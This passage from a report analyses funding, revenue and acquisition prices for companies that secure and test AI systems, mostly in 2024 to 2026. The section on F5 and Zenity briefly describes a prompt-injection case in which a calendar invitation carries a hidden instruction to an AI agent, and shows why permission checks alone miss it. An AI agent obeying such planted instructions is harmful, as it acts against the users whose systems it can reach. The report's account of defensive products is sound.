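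In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods of testing highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The fund is less than a fifth of what Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had asked the government to spend.

Most of the fund may already have gone to one public body. In January 2026 NPL announced that it would run a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it called a cornerstone of the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* also describes the centre as part of the £11 million. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). If all of that comes from the fund, £500,000 remains for anyone else. With tax, the contract costs £12.6 million, which is more than the fund, so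 DSIT may have found some of the money elsewhere.

DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. The centre will develop testing tools and help companies validate their assurance products, so private firms could benefit without receiving a grant. It has modest published targets of at least three research outputs a year, and three joint projects or industry events in total.

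The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an international directory of AI policies, listed the fund as active in July 2026 but named no grant winners. Other public money may reach assurance firms indirectly. In June the government added £100 million to Bridge AI, a scheme that helps British companies adopt AI. It included assurance among the kinds of support on offer but didn't give it a separate budget. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which is almost eleven times the size of the assurance fund.

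## How much venture capital has gone into these companies since 2022?

Investors have put far more into these companies than the British government has, but the total depends on which companies are counted. For 2025 alone, one list adds up to $0.5 billion and another to $6.3 billion. The smaller total covers startups that secure, test or govern AI. The larger defines "AI security" broadly enough to include Tailscale, which sells secure private networks. Both lists start in 2024 or 2025, and most of the evidence for 2022 and 2023 covers cybersecurity companies of every kind.

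### Funding for all cybersecurity companies

Pinpoint Search Group, a cybersecurity recruitment firm, publishes annual totals for cybersecurity funding that cover most of the period. They rose from $9.5 billion in 2024 to $13.97 billion in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Cybersecurity Funding Surges 47% to $14B in Major 2025 Rebound*. Webull's *Billions Back in Play* adds that funding peaked at $20.6 billion in 2021, fell sharply until 2023 and then stabilised, and that the 2025 total almost matched that of 2022. Pinpoint's total was therefore roughly $14 billion for 2022 and probably close to $9.5 billion for 2023.

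Other trackers' totals differ from Pinpoint's and from one another. AppSec Adventures' *The State of the Cybersecurity Market in 2024* (2025) reports Return on Security's 2024 total, and Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Deals Fall 28% as Investment Climbs to $22.3 Billion* (2026) reports S&P Global's totals. *Cybersecurity Fundraising in 2025* gives CyberDB's own count.

| Dataset | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
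|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint | Cybersecurity vendors | $9.5 billion | $13.97 billion | |
| Return on Security | Cybersecurity products and services | $14 billion, 621 rounds | | |
| CyberDB | Cybersecurity fundraising | | $12.4 billion, 640 deals | |
| PitchBook | Cybersecurity venture deals | | Over $11.6 billion, April to December | $5 billion, January to March |
| Crunchbase | Security and privacy startups, seed to growth stage | | $9.4 billion, first half | $10.6 billion, first half |
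| S&P Global | Venture capital and private equity | | $21.48 billion, first half | $22.29 billion, first half, 220 deals |

The PitchBook figure for 2025 is the sum of three quarters. PitchBook's own report gives over $4 billion for the second quarter, Crowdfund Insider's *Cybersecurity Venture Capital Activity Declined Sharply in Q3 2025* (2025) gives $2.6 billion for the third, and Zabelin's *Cybersecurity VC Trends* (2026) gives $5 billion for the fourth. Investment held steady at $5 billion in early 2026, although PitchBook counted the fewest deals since 2018.

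Combining figures from two of these datasets can reverse the apparent trend. Comparing Return on Security's $14 billion for 2024 with CyberDB's $12.4 billion for 2025 gives an 11% fall, but Pinpoint found a 47% rise in 2025.

S&P's totals are about twice Crunchbase's because they include private equity, which often buys established companies outright. Crunchbase includes privacy companies that have little to do with corporate security. Deal counts also vary. The Trident Radar's *2025 cyber funding roundup* counts 1,170 venture deals in 2025, nearly twice CyberDB's 640. The roundup records 228 accelerator places as venture events, though no money changed hands, and excludes them from its dollar totals.

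The largest published total, $119 billion for 2025, is probably a misreading. *AI Drives Record $119 Billion Surge in Cybersecurity Deals* (Leogrande, 2026) cites the investment bank Momentum Cyber for the claim that venture firms invested this amount in cybersecurity across 400 transactions. But Momentum counted 400 acquisitions that year, worth $96 billion, so most of the $119 billion must have been spent on buying whole companies. Momentum's count of 820 financing deals is more useful. AI security firms received 144 of them, more than any other segment.

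### Late reports

Funding databases learn about many rounds weeks or months after they close, so the latest quarter usually looks too small. In April 2026, Crunchbase put first-quarter cybersecurity funding at $4.9 billion, in an article CryptoRank reprinted as *Cybersecurity Funding Holds Up At Robust Levels* (2026). In July, Crunchbase reported $10.6 billion for the first half and $4.4 billion for the second quarter in *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026). That implies $6.2 billion for the first quarter, 27% more than the April figure.

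The same thing seems to have happened a year earlier. Crunchbase first put funding for the second quarter of 2025 at $4.9 billion, according to CryptoRank's *Cybersecurity Funding Surged Higher In Q2* (2025). The July 2026 article describes $4.4 billion as about 30% below that quarter, which implies that the 2025 figure had since risen to about $6.3 billion. Crunchbase may also have changed which companies it classes as security or privacy startups, but late reports are the simpler explanation.

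They also cast doubt on the 30% fall that Crunchbase reported for the second quarter of 2026. If that quarter's total also grows by 27%, it will reach about $5.6 billion, and the fall from the first quarter will shrink to around 10%.

Carta, which makes software for keeping companies' share registers, waits for late data before publishing its full report. Neville (2026) gave early figures in *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* a week after the second quarter ended, but said data would keep coming in, and Carta held its full report until mid-August.

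### How much goes to securing AI?

PitchBook calculates that "AI cyber" companies accounted for 50.5% of cybersecurity venture deals in 2025. *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (Zabelin, 2025) describes them as companies building AI-driven security tools, so the category is mainly AI for security. Of the six startups Zabelin interviewed, 7AI uses AI agents to investigate alerts, while ZioSec tests customers' agents by attacking them. The 50.5% figure doesn't separate companies that use AI for security from those that secure AI systems.

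Crunchbase's categories also don't separate companies that secure AI from companies that use AI to provide security. Its April article reports that most security funding went to companies that also appear in its AI categories. Tenex.AI, which uses AI to deliver ordinary security services, would fit both the security and AI categories, and so would a company that guards chatbots. Crunchbase's figure of $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds for AI-focused security in 2026 includes both kinds of company if it relies on the same categories.

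DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies, does separate them. It sorts American seed deals from PitchBook's data and gives "AI SecOps", software that runs a security team's operations, its own category. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) reported that AI security made up close to a quarter of cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter of 2026, and that all but one of the companies were securing AI agents. Zorz's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) put the share at more than one in three by the third quarter. The number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly in both quarters, so part of the increase in share may come from the smaller total.

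Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor* has the broadest list of "AI security" startups. It uses Crunchbase data on Series A, B and C rounds from January 2024 to December 2025, and counts 175 companies that raised $8.5 billion ($2.16 billion in 2024 and $6.34 billion in 2025). The largest group, network security companies, raised $1.9 billion. Companies that detect attacks or automate the work of security teams raised another $1.2 billion. Saviynt, an identity-management company, alone raised $700 million.

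Only 13 of the 175 companies focus on securing AI systems, and they raised $414 million over the two years, less than 5% of the total. Two of them fall outside the narrow definition, GetReal Security because it detects deepfakes and Jericho Security because it trains staff to resist AI-generated attacks. The other 11 raised about $382 million.

The $414 million also excludes seed rounds, although many companies in this market are too young to have raised anything else. Companies may also stay at the seed stage longer than they used to. Zorz reports a rule of thumb that a startup once needed about $1 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) to raise a Series A, and DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. Plover, an invented guardrail company that began 2026 with $2 million of ARR, would have qualified under the old rule but struggled under the new one.

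New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* includes seed rounds. It covers companies that measure, reduce or govern risks from AI systems, and excludes cybersecurity unless the product deals specifically with AI.

| Quarter | Deals | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 6 | $79.5 million |
| April to June 2025 | 6 | $96.3 million |
| July to September 2025 | 5 | $230.6 million |
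| October to December 2025 | 11 | $137.5 million |
| January to March 2026 | 5 | $273.3 million |

Funding over the four quarters of 2025 totaled $544 million. That is more than the 13 companies raised in two years, but less than a tenth of the $6.34 billion on the broad list.

New Market Pitch's list is incomplete. It includes Runlayer's $11 million round from late 2025, for example, but not the $9 million raised by Helmet Security, which protects the same kind of connection between AI agents and company systems. It lists 28 deals for 2025, while Momentum Cyber counted 144 in AI security, though Momentum may use a wider definition. Some of the listed deals may not belong there. More than half of the money in early 2026 went to LMArena, whose rankings mostly record which answers people prefer.

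The 14 British specialists in Perspective Economics' study raised £68 million from 2022 to 2024, about five times what they had raised in the previous three years. An increase is to be expected if ChatGPT created most of this market, but with so few companies, one or two funding rounds could account for much of it.

### The largest rounds for securing AI

Nearly all the big recent rounds went to companies that protect or control AI agents. The largest of 2026 was Neo's $100 million, raised to hunt "zombie" AI agents (Gerut, 2026). Straiker, which secures businesses' AI agents, raised a $64 million Series A, three times the size of its early-2025 round (Dina, 2026). AIR Security and Bay each announced $50 million after a period of operating without publicity. AIR Security's product checks the plugins an agent uses for malicious instructions (Townsend, 2026), and Bay's checks each action before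 the agent takes it (Dina, 2026).

| Company | When | Amount | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noma Security | July 2025 | $100 million | Security for AI applications and agents |
| Airia | July to September 2025 | $100 million | Security, governance and coordination of AI agents |
| Neo | July 2026 | $100 million | Control of companies' AI agents |
| Straiker | June 2026 | $64 million | Discovery, testing and protection of agents |
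| WitnessAI | January 2026 | $58 million | Control of how staff and agents use data |
| Aurascape | April to June 2025 | $50 million | Control of staff's use of AI tools |
| AIR Security | September 2026 | $50 million | Checks on agents' plugins and skills |
| Bay | November 2026 | $50 million | Approval of agents' actions |

Airia's funding came from its co-founder. It is new money for the company, but it doesn't show whether outside investors would have paid the same price.

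Most rounds are smaller. In the last two months covered here, Rein Security raised $25 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*), Pretxt raised $5 million for software that supervises agents as they work (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*), and Dante Security raised $10 million to assign each agent a human owner (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*). Mint Security announced a $35 million round on 1 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script*).

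These 2026 rounds, the ones on New Market Pitch's list and a $30 million round for Runlayer add up to about $492 million in 13 rounds between January and the start of December. The total excludes LMArena. It is a minimum, because small rounds get little press coverage. It already exceeds the $414 million that the 13 companies on the earlier list raised in 2024 and 2025 combined. Some of the money may have been raised in 2025, since a company leaving stealth often announces everything it has raised so far.

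About $217 million of the $492 million came in the first half of the year. That $217 million is 2% of the $10.6 billion Crunchbase reported for all security and privacy startups. New Market Pitch's deals for the first half of 2025 total $176 million, also about 2% of the total Crunchbase reported at the time. DataTribe's figure of one seed deal in three is consistent with this small share of the money because seed rounds are small and the big late-stage rounds mostly go to other kinds of security company.

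Most of the investors are ordinary venture firms that also fund other software. Lightspeed Venture Partners appears most often on New Market Pitch's list, with five deals, including Straiker, Virtue AI and Fiddler AI. Ballistic Ventures and Evolution Equity Partners both invested in Noma. Marathon led Straiker's Series A, NFX led Dante's round, and Accel and Dell Technologies Capital backed Mint. Sound Ventures and the venture arms of Qualcomm and Samsung backed WitnessAI. In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, funded Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them.

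### One company, $1.4 billion

The total depends heavily on whether the definition includes Cyera. The company raised $400 million in January 2026, $600 million in June at a $12 billion valuation, and another $400 million in September, according to Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026). These rounds total $1.4 billion, nearly three times the combined amount of the 13 rounds that fit the narrow definition.

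Cyera's main product finds where a business keeps sensitive data, checks who can reach it and stops it leaking. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026) lists Cyera among AI security companies in its introduction but calls it a data security platform in the company's entry. Cyera meets the wide definition used earlier but not the narrow one.

| 2026 total | Without Cyera | With Cyera |
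|---|---|---|
| Narrow rounds, January to 1 December | $0.49 billion | $1.89 billion |
| All security and privacy startups, first half (Crunchbase) | $9.6 billion | $10.6 billion |

Including Cyera nearly quadruples the narrow total but adds only about a tenth to the wide one. Even the wide comparison is uncertain, because it is unclear whether Crunchbase counted Cyera's January round in 2026. In an April article, Crunchbase named Cloaked, a consumer privacy company, as the biggest recipient of the first quarter with $375 million, less than Cyera had raised in January. Crunchbase either added Cyera's round later, which would explain almost a third of the upward revision, or dated it to 2025. If it dated the round to 2025, only Cyera's June round belongs in the first half of 2026, and the total without Cyera is $10.0 billion.

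There is a reasonable case for counting part of Cyera. Its chief executive says large customers want to trust what AI agents can see and do before they use more of them. In September, Cyera completed its purchase of Oasis Security, which manages software's access to company systems. If securing AI made up a tenth of Cyera's business, a proportional share of its 2026 funding would be $140 million, more than any round in the table of narrow deals. But a funding round pays for the whole company, and nobody outside Cyera knows how it will divide the money.

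The same blog post puts the combined funding of ten "agentic AI security" startups at $3.6 billion as of March 2026, but Cyera and Saviynt account for about $2.8 billion of that. Three of the others, Torq, 7AI and Dropzone AI, use agents to do a security team's work. The four that mainly secure AI (Noma, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet) had raised about $238 million, or 7% of the total.

### Why the average round is misleading

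A few large rounds make the average much higher than what a typical company raises. The 33 deals on New Market Pitch's list average $24.8 million, but the median is $12.5 million. Five deals account for 56% of the money. Removing LMArena lowers the average by almost $4 million and the median by less than $1 million.

The broader list from Software Strategies Blog has a similar pattern. Its Series A rounds have a mean of $28 million and a median of $20 million, and its Series C rounds have a mean of $119 million and a median of $85 million. One company in ten raised $100 million or more, and together those companies raised 40% of the total funding.

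Funding is even more concentrated outside cybersecurity. Axios (2026), citing PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, reports that American companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year. Over 81% of it went into deals of at least $100 million. A startup that secures AI can therefore struggle to raise money even when total funding is at a record high.

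A median will also be too high if the list of deals behind it misses small ones. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the cybersecurity market?* (2026) puts the median cybersecurity round at $53.5 million for January to April 2026, up from about $14.5 million in 2025. It counted only 28 deals in those four months, while Crunchbase counted nearly 200 in the first three. Rounds probably got larger, but much of the apparent jump must be because New Market Pitch had not yet recorded small rounds.

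### Share sales that bring in no new money

Some of the money in a funding announcement may never reach the company. In a secondary sale, an investor buys existing shares from a founder, an employee or an earlier investor, and the seller keeps the cash. If $10 million of Plover's $25 million round had been used to buy shares from its founders, Plover would have had $15 million to spend, but the headline and most databases would still have shown $25 million.

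The Trident Radar counts secondary sales apart from venture rounds, in a group that also contains debt, grants and stock market listings. There were 306 such deals in 2025. Deals that are entirely secondary sales are easy to separate this way, but rounds that combine new and existing shares are harder to split because the company need not disclose how much of the money it kept. The problem is probably worst for large, late rounds, when early employees own shares worth selling. If so, it inflates broad totals more than narrow ones.

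### Companies relabelled as AI security

Some growth in AI security funding comes from changes in how people describe the same companies. In mid-2025, Crunchbase called Cyera an "AI-enabled data security platform". A year later, it called Cyera a developer of security tools "with a particular focus on AI agents". In April 2026, Crunchbase described Upwind Security, which had just raised $250 million, as a cloud security provider. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026) called it an AI security heavyweight. Counting Upwind's $250 million round would raise the narrow total for 2026 by half.

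Whiting's outlet, CRN, has also used the term more strictly. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) lists companies that secure agents, govern AI, protect it while it runs or red-team it.

Funding totals for a category can also include money that companies raised before they entered it. Software Strategies Blog counts about $40 million of funding for startups that secure the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to other software. About a third of this is a $13.5 million round that Operant AI raised in September 2024 for a different product, before it turned to securing the protocol.

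Startups have a financial reason to adopt the label. According to Zabelin, the median early-stage round in 2025 was 57.1% larger for "AI cyber" companies than for other cybersecurity companies, and the median seed round was 17.5% larger. He puts the average premium over ten years at about 14%, using a geometric mean to reduce the effect of unusual years. A simple average would give 20%.

Software Strategies Blog found the opposite among ten heavily funded security startups, where companies that used AI had raised $283 million on average and the others $378 million. But one of the others, Quantinuum, had raised $925 million, and the remaining three averaged about $195 million. Zabelin's larger dataset is better evidence that AI companies raise more, though it can't show that the AI label is the cause. Investors may prefer the products, or the founders who choose to build them.

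## How much do these companies earn, and what have acquirers paid for them?

Outsiders can't check Gartner's $2.8 billion figure for securing AI by adding up what the sellers earn. Private American companies don't have to publish their revenue, and listed companies can report a small product's revenue as part of a much larger line. Outsiders do have a few customer counts, some loosely defined dollar figures, and the prices that larger companies have paid for startups.

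### What sellers disclose

Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI systems under the name Prisma AIRS. The product's customer count more than tripled in one quarter, to more than 100, according to Eberly in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*, so it probably had fewer than 40 customers three months earlier. If 100 customers each paid $50,000 a year, the price of a guardrail from the invented company Plover, Prisma AIRS would bring in $5 million a year. At ten times that price, it would bring in $50 million, still less than 1% of the $6.33 billion of annual recurring revenue (ARR) that Palo Alto Networks reported for its "next-generation" security products that quarter.

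By June 2026, Palo Alto Networks was calling Prisma AIRS the fastest-scaling product in its history (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). A product that starts with almost no customers can set that record while its sales are still small. ARR for all the company's next-generation products had reached $9.1 billion by the end of its financial year, up 63% (*Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). That total includes identity software and tools for monitoring computer systems, so it can't be used to estimate sales of AI protection.

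SailPoint, which sells software for managing who can access which systems, reports more than $70 million in "AI-driven ARR", about 6% of its total ARR of $1.23 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. That label could cover AI features that help customers manage their human staff's access, which would be AI for security, as well as controls on the customers' own agents. ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal processes, earns more than $1 billion a year from cybersecurity, but that figure covers security products of every kind.

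F5, which sells technology for managing and protecting traffic to applications, agreed in September 2025 to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, a startup that tests AI systems and sells guardrails. The only public clue to CalypsoAI's revenue is that F5 expected the deal to be "immaterial" to its own revenue, meaning too small to affect a reasonable investor's judgement. CalypsoAI could therefore have had several million dollars of sales, but probably not hundreds of millions. *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a year later F5 planned to double its number of specialist salespeople for AI security and expand its marketing of those products even more. This plan is better evidence of the demand F5 hopes for than of its current sales.

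Startups publish customer numbers or growth rates more often than revenue. In four months, Runlayer, which controls the connections between AI agents and company systems, signed eight private companies as customers, each valued above $1 billion. At Plover's price, those customers would pay a total of $400,000 a year, compared with the $42 million Runlayer has raised.

A startup's claim to have "tripled revenue" means little without the starting figure. Growing from $400,000 to $1.2 million triples revenue, as does growing from $20 million to $60 million, but the second adds fifty times as much. Startups often base these claims on annual recurring revenue (ARR), which accounting rules don't define and auditors don't normally check. One company may count only customers who are already paying, while another also counts contracts that haven't started and trials that the customer can cancel.

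The market is small enough to be hard to see in large vendors' accounts. Software Strategies Blog puts the combined revenue of 17 listed security vendors at $56.9 billion a year, based on their latest quarters. Gartner's forecast for total spending on securing AI in 2026 equals 5% of that.

### What acquirers have paid

Some published prices are more reliable than others. A listed company can face legal action if it states a false price in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An announced price comes from the buyer's press release, and a reported price comes from the press or an analyst, often citing unnamed sources.

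| Target | Buyer | Date | Price | Basis of the price | Raised before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | F5 | December 2026 | $700 million | Filed | $185 million |
| Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | | | |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | | | |
| Oasis Security | Cyera | September 2026 (completed) | $1 billion | Reported | $195 million |
| Virtue AI | Fortinet | August 2026 | | | |
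| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | | | |
| Entro | SailPoint | June 2026 | $200 million | Reported | |
| WideField Security | Cisco | June 2026 | Undisclosed | | At least $11.3 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 2026 | | | $22 million |
| Veza | ServiceNow | By March 2026 | About $1 billion | Reported | |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | Announced | |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | | | |
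| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 | | | |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | Undisclosed | | |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 (completed) | About $500 million | Reported | |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 2025 | | | |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | | | |

For some deals with no price in the table, the buyer may have published one later in the notes to its accounts. Deal dates also need checking, because Software Strategies Blog, which gives the prices for Protect AI, Veza and Oasis, puts the CalypsoAI deal in January 2026, four months late. Using that date would put $180 million in the wrong year's total.

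Many of the buyers are established security and networking companies adding a missing product. CrowdStrike, for example, wanted Fiddler to monitor agents and Dreadnode to test them before release (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes bringing AI tools in-house as the theme of much of the year's dealmaking. Fortinet, the firewall company, did the same with Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*). Anaconda, by contrast, sells tools to people who build AI, and it bought Enkrypt to add security and compliance features to them (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*).

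Some of the acquired companies don't clearly belong in this market. Kovar (2026) writes in *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap* that WideField will help Cisco's Splunk business piece together what people, software and agents have done on a network. Much of that is AI for security, because Cisco wants the data for AI agents that investigate attacks. Entro is described as an "AI agent security startup" in the headline of Deutscher's *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (2026), but SailPoint sells identity software.

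The six deals with known prices total about $3.6 billion. Oasis and Veza account for $2 billion of that, but their products control what people and programs of many kinds can access, not just AI agents. Without those two deals, the total is about $1.6 billion.

Some published totals are much larger. Software Strategies Blog counts $72 billion of cybersecurity acquisitions by three buyers (Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow and Alphabet) and describes Palo Alto's acquisitions as a set of products built to secure AI agents. The $72 billion includes $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company, and $2.85 billion for Moveworks, which makes AI agents for office work. Protect AI is the only acquired company in the total that clearly meets the narrow definition, and its reported price is 0.7% of the $72 billion.

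Monthly deal counts have the same weakness. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counted 37 deals in October 2026, but that figure covers cybersecurity of every kind. The companies that announced the significant deals included two AI laboratories, Anthropic and Cohere.

### Three prices for Zenity

Within a week, three different prices appeared for Zenity, which tracks companies' AI agents and limits what they can do. On 30 November, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported talks over a deal worth about $1 billion in cash and stock (Faisal, 2026, *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity*). Three days later, F5 announced a price of about $700 million, a figure also given in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026). *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (Globes, 2026) instead reports $750 million in cash and $150 million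 in stock.

The announced and reported figures may both be right. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026) reports that F5's filing states the price on a "cash-free, debt-free basis". That means the $700 million covers the business alone, and the buyer normally pays extra for any cash the company holds. Zenity probably had plenty, because it had raised $125 million in August. Faisal's *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (2026) explains that F5 will also give Zenity's employees shares, on top of the $700 million, to persuade them to stay. If those shares are worth $150 million and F5 is paying for about $50 million of Zenity's cash, the total comes to $900 million.

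That split is a guess, and Globes' numbers aren't quite consistent. Globes puts each founder's stake at 10% and cash payout at about $100 million, but 10% of $750 million is $75 million. The filed price is better for comparisons.

Zenity's August round valued the company at $500 million, and less than four months later F5 agreed to pay 40% more than that for it. The round was larger than Neo's $100 million round in July. Including it raises the total of the 2026 rounds for companies that secure AI from about $492 million to about $617 million.

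The earliest investors did much better. The venture firm Vertex bought into the 2021 seed round, which valued Zenity at $15 million, and Globes expects Vertex to make 20 to 30 times its seed investment. That is less than the almost 47-fold rise in the company's price since then because Zenity issued new shares in later rounds, so each old share represents a smaller part of the company.

### Price compared with revenue

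Buyers and investors often compare deals by their multiple, which is the price divided by the target's ARR. Plover, valued at $200 million with $4 million of ARR, has a multiple of 50. The multiple that buyers pay for AI security startups is unknown, because no deal for a company that clearly meets the narrow definition has both a public price and public revenue. Some larger deals for other kinds of software company allow a comparison.

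| Target | Buyer | Price | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronosphere (monitors computer systems) | Palo Alto Networks | $3.35 billion | $200 million | 17 |
| Zscaler (network security) | CrowdStrike | $43.9 billion | $3.77 billion | 12 |
| Varonis (data security) | Proofpoint | $6.3 billion | $775 million | 8 |

The Chronosphere figure is the ARR the company added to its new owner's total after the purchase, which may differ from its ARR when the two sides agreed on the price. Varonis's ARR covers only its online subscriptions, so its multiple would be lower than 8 if it were based on all revenue.

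If F5 paid the same multiple for Zenity as Chronosphere's acquirer paid, Zenity would have ARR of about $42 million, or $160,000 for each of its 260 employees. That is plausible for an established software company but high for a startup that has recently raised money to grow, so Zenity's ARR is probably lower and its multiple higher. At $14 million of ARR, the multiple would be 50, the same as Plover's.

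A high multiple can make sense if the buyer wants something other than the target's current sales. F5 and Zenity, for example, had complementary products. F5's equipment carries the traffic between agents and the systems they use, so it can block a request, but it can't determine whether the request fits the agent's task. Zenity learns what each agent is supposed to do, but it can enforce limits only as far as the agent's platform allows. F5 gives the example of a calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction to an agent. Each step the agent then takes may be within its permissions, so a check on permissions alone would miss the attack. F5 says the combined product would block the instruction while still letting the agent read the invitation.

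Staff are another reason. Zenity has more than 30 threat researchers, according to Otto, and they help lead work on the industry's list of the ten most serious risks in agent software. The purchase price comes to $2.7 million per employee. F5's offer of extra shares to keep employees suggests it thinks much of Zenity's value could leave with them.

A large buyer can also sell the product to customers it already has. Suppose a security company buys Plover for $200 million and sells the guardrail to 1,000 of its existing customers for $50,000 a year each. The product would bring in $50 million a year, so the buyer would have paid four times those future annual sales. Building the same guardrail might cost far less than $200 million, but rivals would sign up some of those customers while the company built it.

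The buyer may also pay too much. F5 had reason to want a faster-growing business, because its shares had fallen about 20% in a day in October after it forecast slower revenue growth and lower margins. When it announced the Zenity deal, it cut its forecast for adjusted earnings in the coming year by 75 cents a share, about 4%. F5 evidently expects the purchase to cost more than it earns at first, but Zenity's sales can't be worked out from the cut, which includes the cost of combining the two companies.

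Prices also look high because the expensive deals get the most attention. F5 is paying 3.8 times what investors had put into Zenity, and Cyera paid 5.1 times what investors had put into Oasis. A startup that sells for less than it raised has good reason not to disclose the price.

Cash-flow statements give some hints about the less publicized deals. Fortinet spent only $9.8 million in cash on acquisitions in the first nine months of 2026, although it announced in August that it was buying Virtue AI. Either Virtue AI was cheap, or Fortinet paid partly in shares or completed the deal after September. SailPoint spent $118.2 million on acquisitions in the quarter in which it announced the Entro deal, well below the reported price of $200 million. SailPoint may also have paid partly in shares or completed the deal after the quarter ended, or the press figure may be too high.

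### How acquisitions change the market figures

Outsiders usually can't see a startup's revenue after a large company buys it. Software Strategies Blog found seven publicly traded security vendors that reported how much cash they paid for acquisitions in 2026 but not how much revenue they acquired. Together they paid about $1.36 billion, including $881 million that CrowdStrike paid in half a year. Zscaler disclosed more, reporting that Red Canary, which it had bought, contributed $141 million of annual recurring revenue, and that Zscaler's full-year revenue grew by 20% excluding Red Canary.

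Purchased revenue can also look like growing demand. Palo Alto Networks' next-generation ARR grew by 60% in the year to its third quarter, to $8.13 billion, but by only 28% without CyberArk, an identity company, and Chronosphere. In billions of dollars, the acquisitions therefore contributed:

8.13 / 1.60 × (1.60 − 1.28) ≈ 1.6

More than half of the year's increase came from customers the company gained through acquisitions. For the following quarter, its earnings release gives growth of 63% but no figure that excludes acquisitions.

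An acquisition's effect on market totals depends on which companies the total includes. If a security company with $10 billion of revenue and no AI product bought Plover, a total that excluded the buyer would lose one firm and $3 million of revenue. A total that included all of the buyer's revenue would rise by $10 billion, although end-user spending should stay the same.

Funding totals include money raised by companies that have since been sold. New Market Pitch's totals for AI safety fundraising, for example, still include what Virtue AI and Fiddler AI raised, though both have found buyers. Dividing total funding by the number of independent companies still operating would therefore overstate how much they have raised on average.

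Acquisition prices don't belong in a total of market spending either. F5's $700 million goes to Zenity's shareholders, and none of it pays for a customer's security. If Vertex puts its share into another AI security startup, the same money will appear again as venture funding.

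## How large is the business of testing models and supplying safety data?

Companies that test models for AI laboratories have disclosed more about their revenue than the startups that F5 and its rivals have been buying. By June 2026, Arena, formerly LMArena, had annualized revenue of $100 million. The largest suppliers of training data have revenue of $1 billion a year or more, but outsiders can't tell how much of their work concerns safety.

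| Business | What the customer gets | Usual price | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software and services | Test scores, and records of how a system behaves in use | Subscription, or by volume of use | Companies that build AI applications; AI laboratories |
| Expert red-teaming | A list of attacks that worked, often with advice on fixes | Per project; subscription for automated attacks | AI laboratories; large companies |
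| Interpretability tools | An analysis of what happens inside a model | No standard yet | AI laboratories; companies that train their own models |
| Training and test data | Graded answers, written examples, records of attacks | Per task, per item or per hour | AI laboratories |

### Evaluation software and paid rankings

An insurer with a chatbot for claims might keep 500 past questions with good answers. Whenever developers change the chatbot's model or instructions, evaluation software reruns all 500 questions and scores the new answers, often using a second model. After launch, the same software records each step the chatbot takes so developers can trace a bad answer to its cause. Vendors usually charge a subscription that rises with the number of users or the amount of activity recorded.

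LangChain sells LangSmith, a platform for running, testing and governing AI agents. More than 7,000 organisations use it, including Toyota and Nvidia, according to Dina's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) lists the company's funding rounds, which cover almost the whole life of this business.

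| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Seed | $10 million | |
| February 2024 | Series A | $25 million | |
| October 2025 | Series B | $125 million | $1.25 billion |
| November 2026 | Series C | $300 million | $3 billion |

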